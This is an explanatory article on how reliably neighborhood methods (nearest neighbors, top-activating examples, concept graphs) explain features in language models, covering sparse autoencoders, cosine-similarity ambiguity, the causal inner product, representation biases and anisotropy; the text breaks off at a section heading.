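# How reliable is explaining a learned concept by its neighbors in representation space?

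## What it means to explain a concept by its neighbors

Interpretability research studies what a neural network has learned by examining its internal computations as well as its answers. Those computations consist of unlabeled numbers, often thousands for every word a model reads. Analysts often interpret an internal quantity by looking at the items closest to it. If those items all concern San Francisco, an analyst will probably conclude that the quantity stands for San Francisco. The evidence for such a neighborhood explanation may be a list of the nearest vectors, a few inputs that produce the strongest response, or a map on which related concepts sit together. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) notes that existing analyses of language models describe learned features almost exclusively by lists of top tokens or by the features' vectors.

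### Representations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This vector of internal activations is the input's representation at that layer. A representation with $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in the same space. Researchers measure how much of a direction an input contains by multiplying its representation by the direction entry by entry and adding the results. This sum, called the dot product, is the input's score on that direction. A neuron is the simplest case, because its activation is a single entry in the representation.

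Single neurons are often hard to explain because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If so, the concepts lie along directions that don't match any single neuron, and researchers have to find those directions.

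Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), for this purpose. It learns to rebuild representations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their encoder computes an activation for each dictionary entry $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

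Here $x$ is the representation, $w_i$ is a learned vector and $b_i$ is a learned number. In words: take the input's score on $w_i$, add a constant, and replace any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the representation:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed vector plus the sum of each entry's direction $d_i$ scaled by its activation. Training reduces the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while penalizing total activation, which pushes most activations to zero.

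Each dictionary entry is a feature, with an activation that changes from input to input and a fixed decoder direction $d_i$. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses the same term for this column of the decoder. Training fits the encoder weights $w_i$ separately from $d_i$, so two features can add nearly the same vector to the reconstructed representation and still fire on different inputs. Explanations based on activations therefore use different information about a feature than explanations based on decoder directions.

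An SAE also captures only part of a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. The vectors rebuilt from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features may miss up to 35% of it. A neighborhood explanation can describe a neuron, a direction or a feature, and "unit" here means any of the three.

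### Nearest neighbors

To explain a unit by its nearest neighbors, an analyst picks a vector to stand for it, a pool of other vectors and a measure of nearness. The vector might be a feature's decoder direction or the representation of a word, and the pool might be every feature in one dictionary or every word in a vocabulary. A program ranks the pool by nearness to the vector, and the analyst reads the top of the list.

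The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so the lengths don't affect it. Ranking by dot product instead can give different neighbors, and neither measure is wrong, so the analyst has to choose one. For example, compared with the vector (1, 0), the candidate (0.9, 0.1) has a higher cosine similarity than (3, 3), at 0.99 against 0.71, but a lower dot product, at 0.9 against 3.

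Also, an analyst who asks for ten neighbors gets ten, even when the pool contains nothing close. Without the similarity values, a reader can't tell whether many items are close to the concept or none are.

Explaining a concept by its neighbors assumes that concepts close together in the network's space are also close in meaning. Anthropic found features for Alcatraz Island and the Golden State Warriors near a Golden Gate Bridge feature, and concluded that the model's organization of concepts corresponds "at least somewhat" to human notions of similarity. A few well-chosen neighborhoods can illustrate this claim about the whole model, but they can't establish it.

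### Top-activating examples

Here the neighbors are inputs. An analyst runs a chosen probing dataset through the model, records the unit's activation on every input and sorts the inputs by activation, then reads the top 10 or 20 and writes a label for what they share. The practice comes from work on images, where researchers commonly studied the nine pictures that most activated a unit. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that those nine may reflect only one of several kinds of thing the unit responds to strongly.

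People cannot label millions of features by hand, so a language model usually generates automatic labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text, then showed a language model 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked. All of these settings affect the label. A feature that depends on a long passage will be hard to interpret from a 32-token excerpt. Excerpts taken only from the highest activations gave concise labels that missed much of what the feature responded to, while excerpts spread evenly over all activation levels sometimes gave labels too broad to be informative.

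The probing dataset can also determine whether a feature has any examples to read at all. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% of the features never fired on the web sample, but only about 1% never fired on a collection closer to the SAE's training data. So about 14% of the features had examples to read only in the second collection.

A label written this way implies that the unit stands for whatever its top examples share, and that weaker activations are fainter cases of the same thing. It also tends to suggest that the network represents this concept separately. An early result suggests that coherent examples alone don't justify that conclusion. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) collected the images that scored highest on individual units of a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and those that scored highest on random directions. Both sets looked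 equally meaningful. For example, the top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. Sorting by almost any direction can bring similar inputs to the top, because similar inputs have similar representations.

### Concept graphs

A concept graph extends the idea from one unit to thousands. The analyst chooses which features to include, computes a similarity or co-occurrence rate for every pair, and either keeps each feature's strongest links or projects all the features onto a two-dimensional map.

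Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built such a graph from a biology textbook. They count a feature as present in a sentence when its strongest activation there passes a threshold set for that feature, and as present in a chapter when it is present in any of the chapter's sentences. For features $a$ and $b$, the strength of the link is the Jaccard score:

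$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}$$

$C_{ab}$ is the number of text units that contain both features, $C_{aa}$ is the number that contain feature $a$, and $C_{bb}$ is the number that contain feature $b$. If two features appear in 20 sentences each and share 10 of them, they score 10/30, or 0.33. The score can change completely with the size of the text unit. For example, two features that never share a sentence but appear in exactly the same chapters score 0 by sentence and 1 by chapter.

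The choice of features matters just as much. Winnicki and colleagues first removed features for punctuation, formatting and general prose, and favored features that were active mainly in particular chapters. Their graph then recovered the book's chapter structure. As the paper acknowledges, the filtering used the chapter labels, although the layout did not. Part of the agreement therefore came from the choice of features.

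Many researchers do the flattening step with UMAP, which places points on a plane so that close neighbors in the original space tend to stay close. Bricken and colleagues made a UMAP map of 4,608 features from two dictionaries. A plane cannot preserve all the distances of a space with hundreds of dimensions, so gaps and borders on such a map may come from the method. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) mapped 36,864 features of a small model, SmolLM2, by their descriptions. They had a language model describe each feature from its top 16 contexts, turned the descriptions into vectors with a separate text model, and arranged those vectors. Neighbors on this map have similar descriptions, but their decoder directions may not be close, and any mistake in a description moves the feature's point.

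A concept graph implies that the model organizes its concepts into groups and that the links reflect that organization. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this at a coarse scale in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They ran 50,000 documents through Google's Gemma 2 2B model and grouped SAE features that fired within the same 256 tokens. All five measures of co-occurrence they tried produced a separate cluster for code and mathematics. They also grouped the features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, without using co-occurrence, and the two groupings agreed far better than shuffled labels would. This suggests that features that fire together tend to have similar directions, for groups as large as code and prose. It is weak evidence for any single link, because shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat. A co-occurrence link may also reflect only the text, since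 "cell" and "membrane" appear in the same sentences in any biology book, whatever the model does with them.

Some researchers use neighborhoods only to generate guesses. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) link prompts with similar representations to find candidate features. An AI agent then proposes competing labels and tests them on prompts written for the purpose. A misleading neighborhood wastes some time in this design, but the conclusion depends on the tests.

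### Four meanings of "reliable"

A label can fit every example an analyst reads and still describe the feature poorly. Suppose a feature fires on eight sentences in a small collection. The three on which it fires most strongly are about one particular bridge, and the other five are about travel in general, such as a late train or a hotel booking. An analyst reads only those three and labels the feature "that bridge". The label fits all three, but only 3 of the 8 sentences on which the feature fires, or 38%. Suppose also that the collection has six sentences about the bridge in total. The feature fires on three of them, or 50%. The analyst can't calculate either percentage from the top three sentences alone.

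The 38% is the label's **specificity**, which is how often the labelled concept is present when the unit is active. The 50% is its **sensitivity**, which is how often the unit is active when the concept is present. A different label can raise one and lower the other. If bridge sentences count as travel, the label "travel" has a specificity of 100%. But if the collection has 80 travel sentences, the feature is active on only 8 of them, and sensitivity falls to 10%.

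Bricken and colleagues measured both specificity and sensitivity for a feature that responds to Arabic script, a concept that a program can check character by character. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Specificity rose with activation strength, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation exceeded 5. An analyst who reads only the top examples therefore sees the feature where it is most specific. The feature also missed some Arabic tokens, such as several instances of the prefix for "the", and a different Arabic feature fired on those. A gap in sensitivity can thus mean that several features share a concept. Bricken and colleagues picked this case because it was easy to check, and few concepts can be identified by their characters alone.

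The terms in this area are easy to confuse. Many papers treat the label as a predictor of the feature, rather than the reverse, and report precision and recall. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall because it covers every text on which the feature fires, but low precision because it also covers many others. If the feature is treated as the predictor instead, it has high specificity and low sensitivity. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also treats the label as the predictor when it likens tests that generate new examples from a label to precision.

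A label is **stable** if other reasonable choices would produce the same label. If the analyst had searched a collection with no bridge sentences, the top three sentences would all have been about travel, and so would the label. Researchers described a failure of this kind in the language model BERT in 2021 and called it an "interpretability illusion". Stability does not guarantee accuracy, since five analysts who read the same three sentences will all write "that bridge" even if that label is wrong.

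The remaining meaning is **agreement with what the unit does to the output**. Researchers check this by steering, which means changing the unit's activation while the model runs and looking at the resulting text. If a higher activation makes the model write about ticket prices, the explanation "that bridge" may describe some of the feature's inputs, but it misdescribes its effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and finance, but amplifying it turned the model's output toward war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

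In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) turn the steering test into a score. They set the feature to zero and record the share of continuations that contain the labelled concept, then try a range of other strengths and keep the highest share. The score is the gain between the two shares divided by the largest gain possible. If the concept appears in 10% of texts at zero and 55% at the best strength, the score is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. Keeping the best of several strengths favors the label, so a low score is stronger evidence against it.

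In practice, a label can do well in one sense and badly in another. Puri and colleagues studied published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Each label came with a popular score that measures how well a language model can predict the neuron's activations from the label. The top tenth of neurons by that score did only slightly better than neurons overall when a language model wrote new sentences from the label to test whether the neuron would fire. They did worse than neurons overall on purity, the researchers' measure of whether strong activations belong to the labelled concept alone.

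## Proofs and small networks: does a model determine what is near what?

Explaining a unit by its nearest neighbors assumes that the network determines which vectors are near each other. Researchers can check this assumption exactly in models simple enough to solve on paper, and it is often false there because one model can have several different sets of neighbors while making the same predictions. How much this matters for a real network depends on its architecture and training.

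### Rescaling the dimensions

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a simple recommender system. Its data are a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model learns two matrices, $A$ and $B$, and predicts the table as $XAB^\top$. Each row of $XA$ is a user vector, each row of $B$ is an item vector, and their dot product is the predicted score. People commonly use cosine similarity between item vectors to find similar items, although the model learned these vectors for use in dot products.

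Let $D$ be any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal. Then

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A D D^{-1} B^\top = AB^\top$$

Multiplying one dimension of the user vectors by some number and dividing the same dimension of the item vectors by it leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosine similarities between items.

A small example shows that this can change which of two candidates, $a$ and $b$, is nearest to a vector $q$. Suppose the model computes its output with the readout weights (1, 2). We then double the first dimension, halve the second, and rescale the weights the opposite way, to (0.5, 4).

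| | Original vector | Cosine with $q$ | Output | Stretched vector | Cosine with $q$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | (2, 0.5) | 1 | 3 |
| $a$ | (1, 0.2) | 0.83 | 1.4 | (2, 0.1) | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| $b$ | (0.3, 1) | 0.88 | 2.3 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.90 | 2.3 |

Before the stretch, $b$ is nearer to $q$ than $a$ is, but afterward $a$ is nearer. The outputs are identical, so an analyst could not use tests of the model's behavior to find out which list of neighbors is right.

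Whether a trained model has this freedom depends on its regularizer, the term in the training objective that penalizes large values. Steck and colleagues compared two common ones:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda \|AB^\top\|^2$$

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda \left(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right)$$

The first objective contains $A$ and $B$ only as the product $AB^\top$, so every choice of $D$ gives an equally good solution. Its regularizer is equivalent to training with randomly deleted inputs, and in earlier experiments it gave better predictions on new data than the second. Steck and colleagues showed that when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero, while another gives quite different similarities with the same predictions.

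The second objective penalizes the user vectors and the item vectors separately, so the dimensions can no longer be rescaled freely. Suppose that on one dimension the squared entries add up to 16 for users and 1 for items, for a penalty of 17. Halving the user entries and doubling the item entries doesn't change the predictions, but it makes both sums 4 and lowers the penalty to 8. Any other scaling gives a larger penalty. The solution is therefore unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosine similarity. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique similarities also best match meaning.

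Steck and colleagues illustrated the result with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Three scalings that the first objective allows, and the one solution of the second, produced very different item similarities, which they compared by eye. The proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may have different regularizers, but they did not show this.

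Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the algebra but disputes the conclusion, attributing the problem to training a model on dot products and then comparing its vectors by cosine. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the model can't use a rescaling, because it would change the length of some vectors. Bouhsine lists image-and-caption models such as CLIP and many sentence-embedding models among those trained with this constraint. Cosine similarity, dot product and distance also rank neighbors identically when all vectors have length 1.

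Setting the vectors' lengths to 1 after training does not help, because cosine similarity already divides by length. In the stretched example, $a$ would still be nearer.

Bouhsine's proof misses a special case. Four items at (±0.71, ±0.71) all have length 1. Multiplying the first dimension by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 keeps them at length 1, yet the cosine between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rises from 0 to 0.5. A large and varied collection of items is very unlikely to be arranged this way, so the reply holds in practice for models trained under the constraint. It applies less well to the hidden layers of a language model, because the training objective does not usually compare those vectors at unit length.

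### Any invertible map

Stretching along the axes is only one way to change a representation without changing the output. Let $h$ be a representation, $w$ a vector of readout weights, and $M$ any invertible matrix, which may rotate, stretch or shear the space. Replace $h$ by $h' = Mh$ and $w$ by $w' = M^{-\top}w$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The output is the same:

$$w'^\top h' = w^\top M^{-1} M h = w^\top h$$

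Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, extend the argument to the whole network after a given layer. If the rest of the network computes $f(h)$ from the layer's output $h$, then for any invertible matrix $M$, a network that receives $Mh$ can apply $M^{-1}$ first and compute the same answer. They conclude that a network's behavior determines its representations only up to an invertible linear map, so it does not determine the angles between them.

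A language model's output probabilities also don't determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model gives each possible next token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final representation of the text so far, and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's unembedding vector, which the model uses to score that token as output. Adding one constant vector to every unembedding vector changes all the scores for a given text by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but the angles can change a great deal. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but after adding (5, 5) to both, it is 0.98.

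*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) helps identify which claims about a representation still hold after such changes. It sorts common quantities by the widest class of transformations that leaves them unchanged. Some of its results are below.

| Transformation | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift | Number of dimensions in use; whether one subspace lies inside another |
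| Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and shift | Also angles and cosine similarities between directions, and nearest-neighbor agreement between representations |
| Rotation, reflection and shift | Also lengths, distances, the size of a steering change, and an SAE's reconstruction error |

This weakness therefore doesn't affect every kind of neighborhood explanation. Suppose an analyst transforms a model's representations by $M$ and adjusts an existing SAE to match. Yao and colleagues show that every feature then has exactly the same activation on every input, so its top-activating examples stay the same, as does any concept graph built from co-occurrence. But the cosine similarities between decoder directions change, and so do each feature's nearest neighbors. Unless $M$ only rotates or reflects, training a new SAE on the transformed representations, instead of adjusting the existing one,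 would minimize a different error and might produce different features.

According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), *All or None* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if models have identical next-token probabilities, a linear property holds either in all of them or in none. Next-token probabilities can therefore determine whether a model has a certain linear structure without determining the angles within it.

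Yao and colleagues accept the objection that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, because training returns one particular set of weights. But they answer that anyone who attributes those angles to more than that one training run has to show that they recur in other runs.

### The causal inner product

Another response is to find a measure of nearness that gives the same answer for every $M$. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed the causal inner product in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. An inner product is a rule, such as the dot product, that turns two vectors into a number and defines lengths and angles. The causal inner product must give zero for the directions of any two causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is male or female and whether it is English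 or French. Park and colleagues find a concept's direction by averaging the differences between the unembedding vectors of paired words, such as "king" and "queen".

In practice, the formula uses the covariance $\Sigma$ of the unembedding vectors, a matrix that records how widely the vocabulary spreads in each direction:

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe: multiply each vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, then take the ordinary dot product. This step, called whitening, reshapes the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions. Transforming the unembedding vectors by $M$ turns $\Sigma$ into $M\Sigma M^\top$, and the two changes cancel:

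$$(Mu)^\top (M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1} (Mv) = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

The measure removes the ambiguity for unembedding vectors, but it isn't the only one that does. A covariance that weighted each word by its frequency would also cancel $M$ and would give different angles. So the case for this particular inner product has to come from evidence that its angles match meaning.

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), that evidence came from the last layer of Llama 2 7B, where the directions for causally separable concepts, such as gender and English-to-French translation, were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product.

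*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply by Golechha, Bushnaq and others, repeated later experiments of this kind with concepts that should not have given the same results. Words for joy were perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way. Categories of unrelated objects, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same pattern as real categories of animals, and so did an unembedding matrix filled with random numbers.

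The reply gives two reasons. First, if a space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and the expected relations then hold for any categories, even invented ones. Second, although real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or about 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. Finding that two concepts are nearly perpendicular is therefore weak evidence unless their cosine similarity is clearly closer to 0 than this. The objection doesn't affect the algebra of the causal inner product, but it removes much of the reason to think that angles under that inner product reveal how a model organizes concepts.

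Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the measure is useful by using a concept's direction in one language to predict its direction in another, across 17 models and four language pairs. One method only rotated one language's space onto the other's, and another whitened both spaces first. They also tried whitening with a fake covariance that had the same amounts of spread but in random directions. Real whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and fake whitening beat the plain rotation 51.0% of the time, so they found no sign that the real directions mattered. The test measured transfer between languages, so it doesn't show how whitening affects a neighbor list. But if whitening uncovered the true arrangement of concepts, one would expect it to help here.

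They also found that the choice of measure matters a lot. Concept directions taken from a model's activations, including SAE decoder directions, lay mostly where the vocabulary vectors vary little, while differences between the unembedding vectors of word pairs lay mostly where the vocabulary vectors vary widely. Whitening enlarges the concept directions relative to the word-pair differences, so it would change the ranking in many comparisons.

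Lee and colleagues point out that the theory behind the causal inner product covers only the last layer, while many interpretability studies look at middle layers. For inner layers, Hu and colleagues propose replacing $\Sigma^{-1}$ with $(\mathcal{D}\mathcal{D}^\top)^{-1}$, where the columns of $\mathcal{D}$ are the directions in a learned dictionary. This rule also gives the same angles for every $M$, provided the dictionary transforms along with the representations. But when there are as many independent directions as dimensions, it makes the dictionary's directions exactly perpendicular whatever they are, so here too the perpendicularity comes partly from the definition.

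### What a transformer and its training settle

The argument for an arbitrary $M$ assumes that the rest of the network can change in whatever way is needed to compensate for $M$. A transformer, the standard design for language models, can't always do this, and how freely $M$ can be chosen differs between parts of the transformer.

The freedom is widest inside attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a transformer. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token and compares them by dot product. In the basic design, applying any invertible linear map to the queries and a compensating map to the keys leaves the model's function unchanged. Yao and colleagues show that some of this freedom remains when the model also encodes token positions by rotating these vectors, as many current models do. They discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory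 by discarding tokens according to the cosine similarity of their keys. KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept that the method works but dispute that key similarities can explain why.

Neighborhood explanations more often use the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Normalization layers limit which $M$ are possible there. A common type, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its size and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. A general $M$ would change the size of different vectors by different factors, and the weights that follow could not undo that. Rotations and uniform scaling remain possible, but they don't change the angles between vectors, so this particular ambiguity doesn't affect cosine similarity in the stream.

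Vectors become ambiguous again just after the gain, because doubling one gain and halving the matching weights in the next layer doesn't change the output. This is the diagonal freedom that Steck and colleagues described. It also applies to the unembedding vectors, unless the model uses the same vectors to represent its input tokens. Two analysts may list different neighbors for the same token if one reads vectors before the gain and the other reads them after it.

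Training further narrows the choice of $D$. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, favors balanced scales when it applies to both sides of a product, much like the second regularizer above. Gradient descent has a similar effect even without weight decay. For a model that depends only on $AB^\top$, gradient descent in very small steps keeps the matrix $A^\top A - B^\top B$ constant throughout training. If both matrices start close to zero, this difference stays close to zero, so the two sides end up with matching scales. In practice, then, even training with the first regularizer, which permits any $D$, leads to a particular one, though a different starting point can lead to a different $D$.

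*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, from 2024, uses the same kind of tendency to explain why ordinary angles sometimes reflect meaning reasonably well, even though a language model's training objective doesn't single them out. Its analysis suggests that gradient descent can favor solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular. Real training usually uses the optimizer Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so results for plain gradient descent may not carry over exactly. Still, the neighbors in a trained network aren't arbitrary. The network's behavior only partly determines its geometry, but the training procedure narrows the remaining options in a systematic way, which can favor some concepts over others.

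### An easy and a hard property, learned equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured such a preference directly. They trained small networks to report two independent properties of an input made of 32 zeros and ones. (They call these properties features, in a broader sense than an SAE's features.) The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries added up to an odd number. The networks learned to report both perfectly, including on inputs not in the training data.

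The researchers then measured how much of the variation in representations at the last hidden layer, just before the output, could be predicted from each property alone. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report over 50% for the easy property and about 5% for the hard one. Both properties had the same role at this layer, since each determined one output.

What would this do to a list of neighbors? Consider a simplified version of the layer, with seven independent yes-or-no properties that each move the representation along a separate perpendicular direction. The easy property accounts for 50% of the variance, the hard one for 5%, and five others for 9% each. After subtracting the average representation, the cosine similarity of two inputs is

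$$\cos = 1 - 2 \times (\text{share of variance on which they differ})$$

Differing on the hard property lowers the similarity by 0.10, on one of the five others by 0.18, and on the easy property by 1.00. With the easy property at just over 50%, as in the experiment, every input that shares it ranks above every input that doesn't, regardless of their other properties.

The hard property has little influence on the order. Suppose two random candidates both share the easy property with the starting input, but only one also shares the hard property. The one that doesn't share it is still nearer if it matches the input on more of the five remaining properties than the other does, which happens 38% of the time. If the hard property had no influence, the figure would be 50%. In a very large pool, the first ten neighbors might match on all seven properties, including the hard one, but nothing in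 the list would draw attention to it. An analyst would most likely describe the network as detecting the easy property and miss half of its task.

Maps would mislead in the same way. In the actual networks, the two directions with the most variance showed two clean clusters, separated by the easy property alone. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two directions, the network's outputs were still perfect for the easy property, but they were no better than chance for the hard one until at least four directions were kept. The mapping method t-SNE, which concentrates on close neighbors, did somewhat better when there was one easy property, but it also hid the hard property when there were several easy ones.

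The hard property affected the output despite its low variance. The researchers computed the average difference between representations with and without a property, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer for that property on every input and left the other answer unchanged, except with extremely large changes along the hard direction. Flipping the answer for the hard property took a smaller change than flipping the answer for the easy one. The rescaling argument leads to the same conclusion, because stretching the hard direction by a factor of about 3.2 and shrinking its readout weights to match would give it as much variance as the easy one without changing the outputs.

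Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two main causes. The first is the order of learning. The network learned the easy property almost at once, and the variance devoted to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network improved on the hard one. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second cause is that a network can compute a complicated property in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of these two is true" as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each method leaves different intermediate results in the representation, so the variance that serves the hard property spreads over several patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted all patterns of the four relevant entries and also trained on the hard property first.

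A property present in 10% of the training inputs also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers that reported several properties in sequence, those reported earlier generally took up more. The bias sometimes favored the harder property. Combining Adam with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly reversed the bias in some of the small networks. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that it always favors the easier property.

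Using a different measure does not remove the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by which inputs each one treats as similar, and some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. Cosine distance gave much the same result as ordinary distance. They also suggest that SAEs may have the same problem, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and large variations contribute most to the error. If so, a weakly represented concept might have no feature in the dictionary, and therefore no neighbors to examine, but they did not test this.

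These were small networks on artificial tasks, where the researchers knew in advance what to look for. Nobody has a full list of the properties a large language model computes, so a missing one is harder to notice. Still, the strongly represented properties in these experiments were real and affected the output. The researchers also trained new classifiers on the representations, using a task for which the easy and hard properties were equally useful. When both properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. The geometry of a representation can therefore influence what a later system learns from it.

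Lampinen and colleagues end with an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step turns one encrypted value into another, and decrypting the result gives exactly what the same step would have produced on the original data. Yet the system's internal states look like noise to anyone without the key. Secure versions also add randomness, so two encryptions of the same number need not resemble each other. A nearest-neighbor search would find nothing meaningful, even though the states contain all the information and the system uses it at every step.

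There is no evidence that trained networks work like this. Encrypted computation is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues think that such limits may push learning systems toward simpler formats. Still, the example shows that a system can use a concept reliably without placing similar cases near each other.

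## Measurements of trained language models: when a few dimensions decide the neighbors

In the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, one easy property accounted for about half of the variation in a representation. The imbalance is greater in some layers of real language models, where a single dimension out of hundreds or thousands can largely determine which words have a high cosine similarity, even if that dimension has little to do with what the words mean.

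### High similarity between unrelated items

If representations pointed equally in all directions, two unrelated ones would have a cosine similarity near 0. In many language models the representations crowd into a few directions instead, and unrelated items look similar. This crowding is called anisotropy, and its usual measure is the expected cosine similarity of a random pair:

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos(x, y)\right]$$

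Here $x$ and $y$ are the representations of two randomly chosen words or sentences. A value near 1 means that almost any two items look alike.

A shared component alone can produce a high cosine similarity, as in the earlier example of unembedding vectors. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. If both gain a component of length 3 in the third dimension, their dot product becomes 9 and each has length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine similarity rises to 0.9.

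A high baseline doesn't necessarily change a vector's list of neighbors. If all the original vectors have length 1 and gain this same component, a cosine similarity of $c$ becomes $(c + 9)/10$. Values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 become 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so their order stays the same.

The order of neighbors can change when the extra component differs between items. Suppose (1, 0, 3) represents a word, (1, 0, 0.5) a synonym, and (0, 1, 3) an unrelated word. The first two dimensions encode meaning, and the third encodes something else, such as position in the text. The word's cosine similarity is 0.71 with its synonym and 0.90 with the unrelated word.

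Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found that random pairs of representations had average similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 in 21 language models. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how thoroughly languages mix among each token's five nearest neighbors. Subtracting the average representation from every token's representation removes the shared component, but it changed this score by only 0.003 on average. Individual neighbors may have changed without affecting the score, but the high average similarity did not determine which languages were near each other.

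The baseline also depends on which vectors an analyst takes from a model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state from token to token. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, while the token outputs, averaged over each sentence, had an average similarity of 0.45. A similarity of 0.9 would therefore be unusually low for the final states but fairly high for the averaged outputs.

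An analyst can measure the baseline instead of assuming it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for cases in which one layer of a Llama model partly cancels what the previous layer added, and counts any cosine similarity below −0.1. To check this cutoff, the researchers compared what neighboring layers added for different tokens, where they expected no cancellation. These cosine similarities had a standard deviation of 0.033. The formula for random vectors, $1/\sqrt{d}$, gives 0.016 for the model's 4,096 dimensions, so using it would have made the cutoff look about twice as strict as it was.

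### A handful of dimensions

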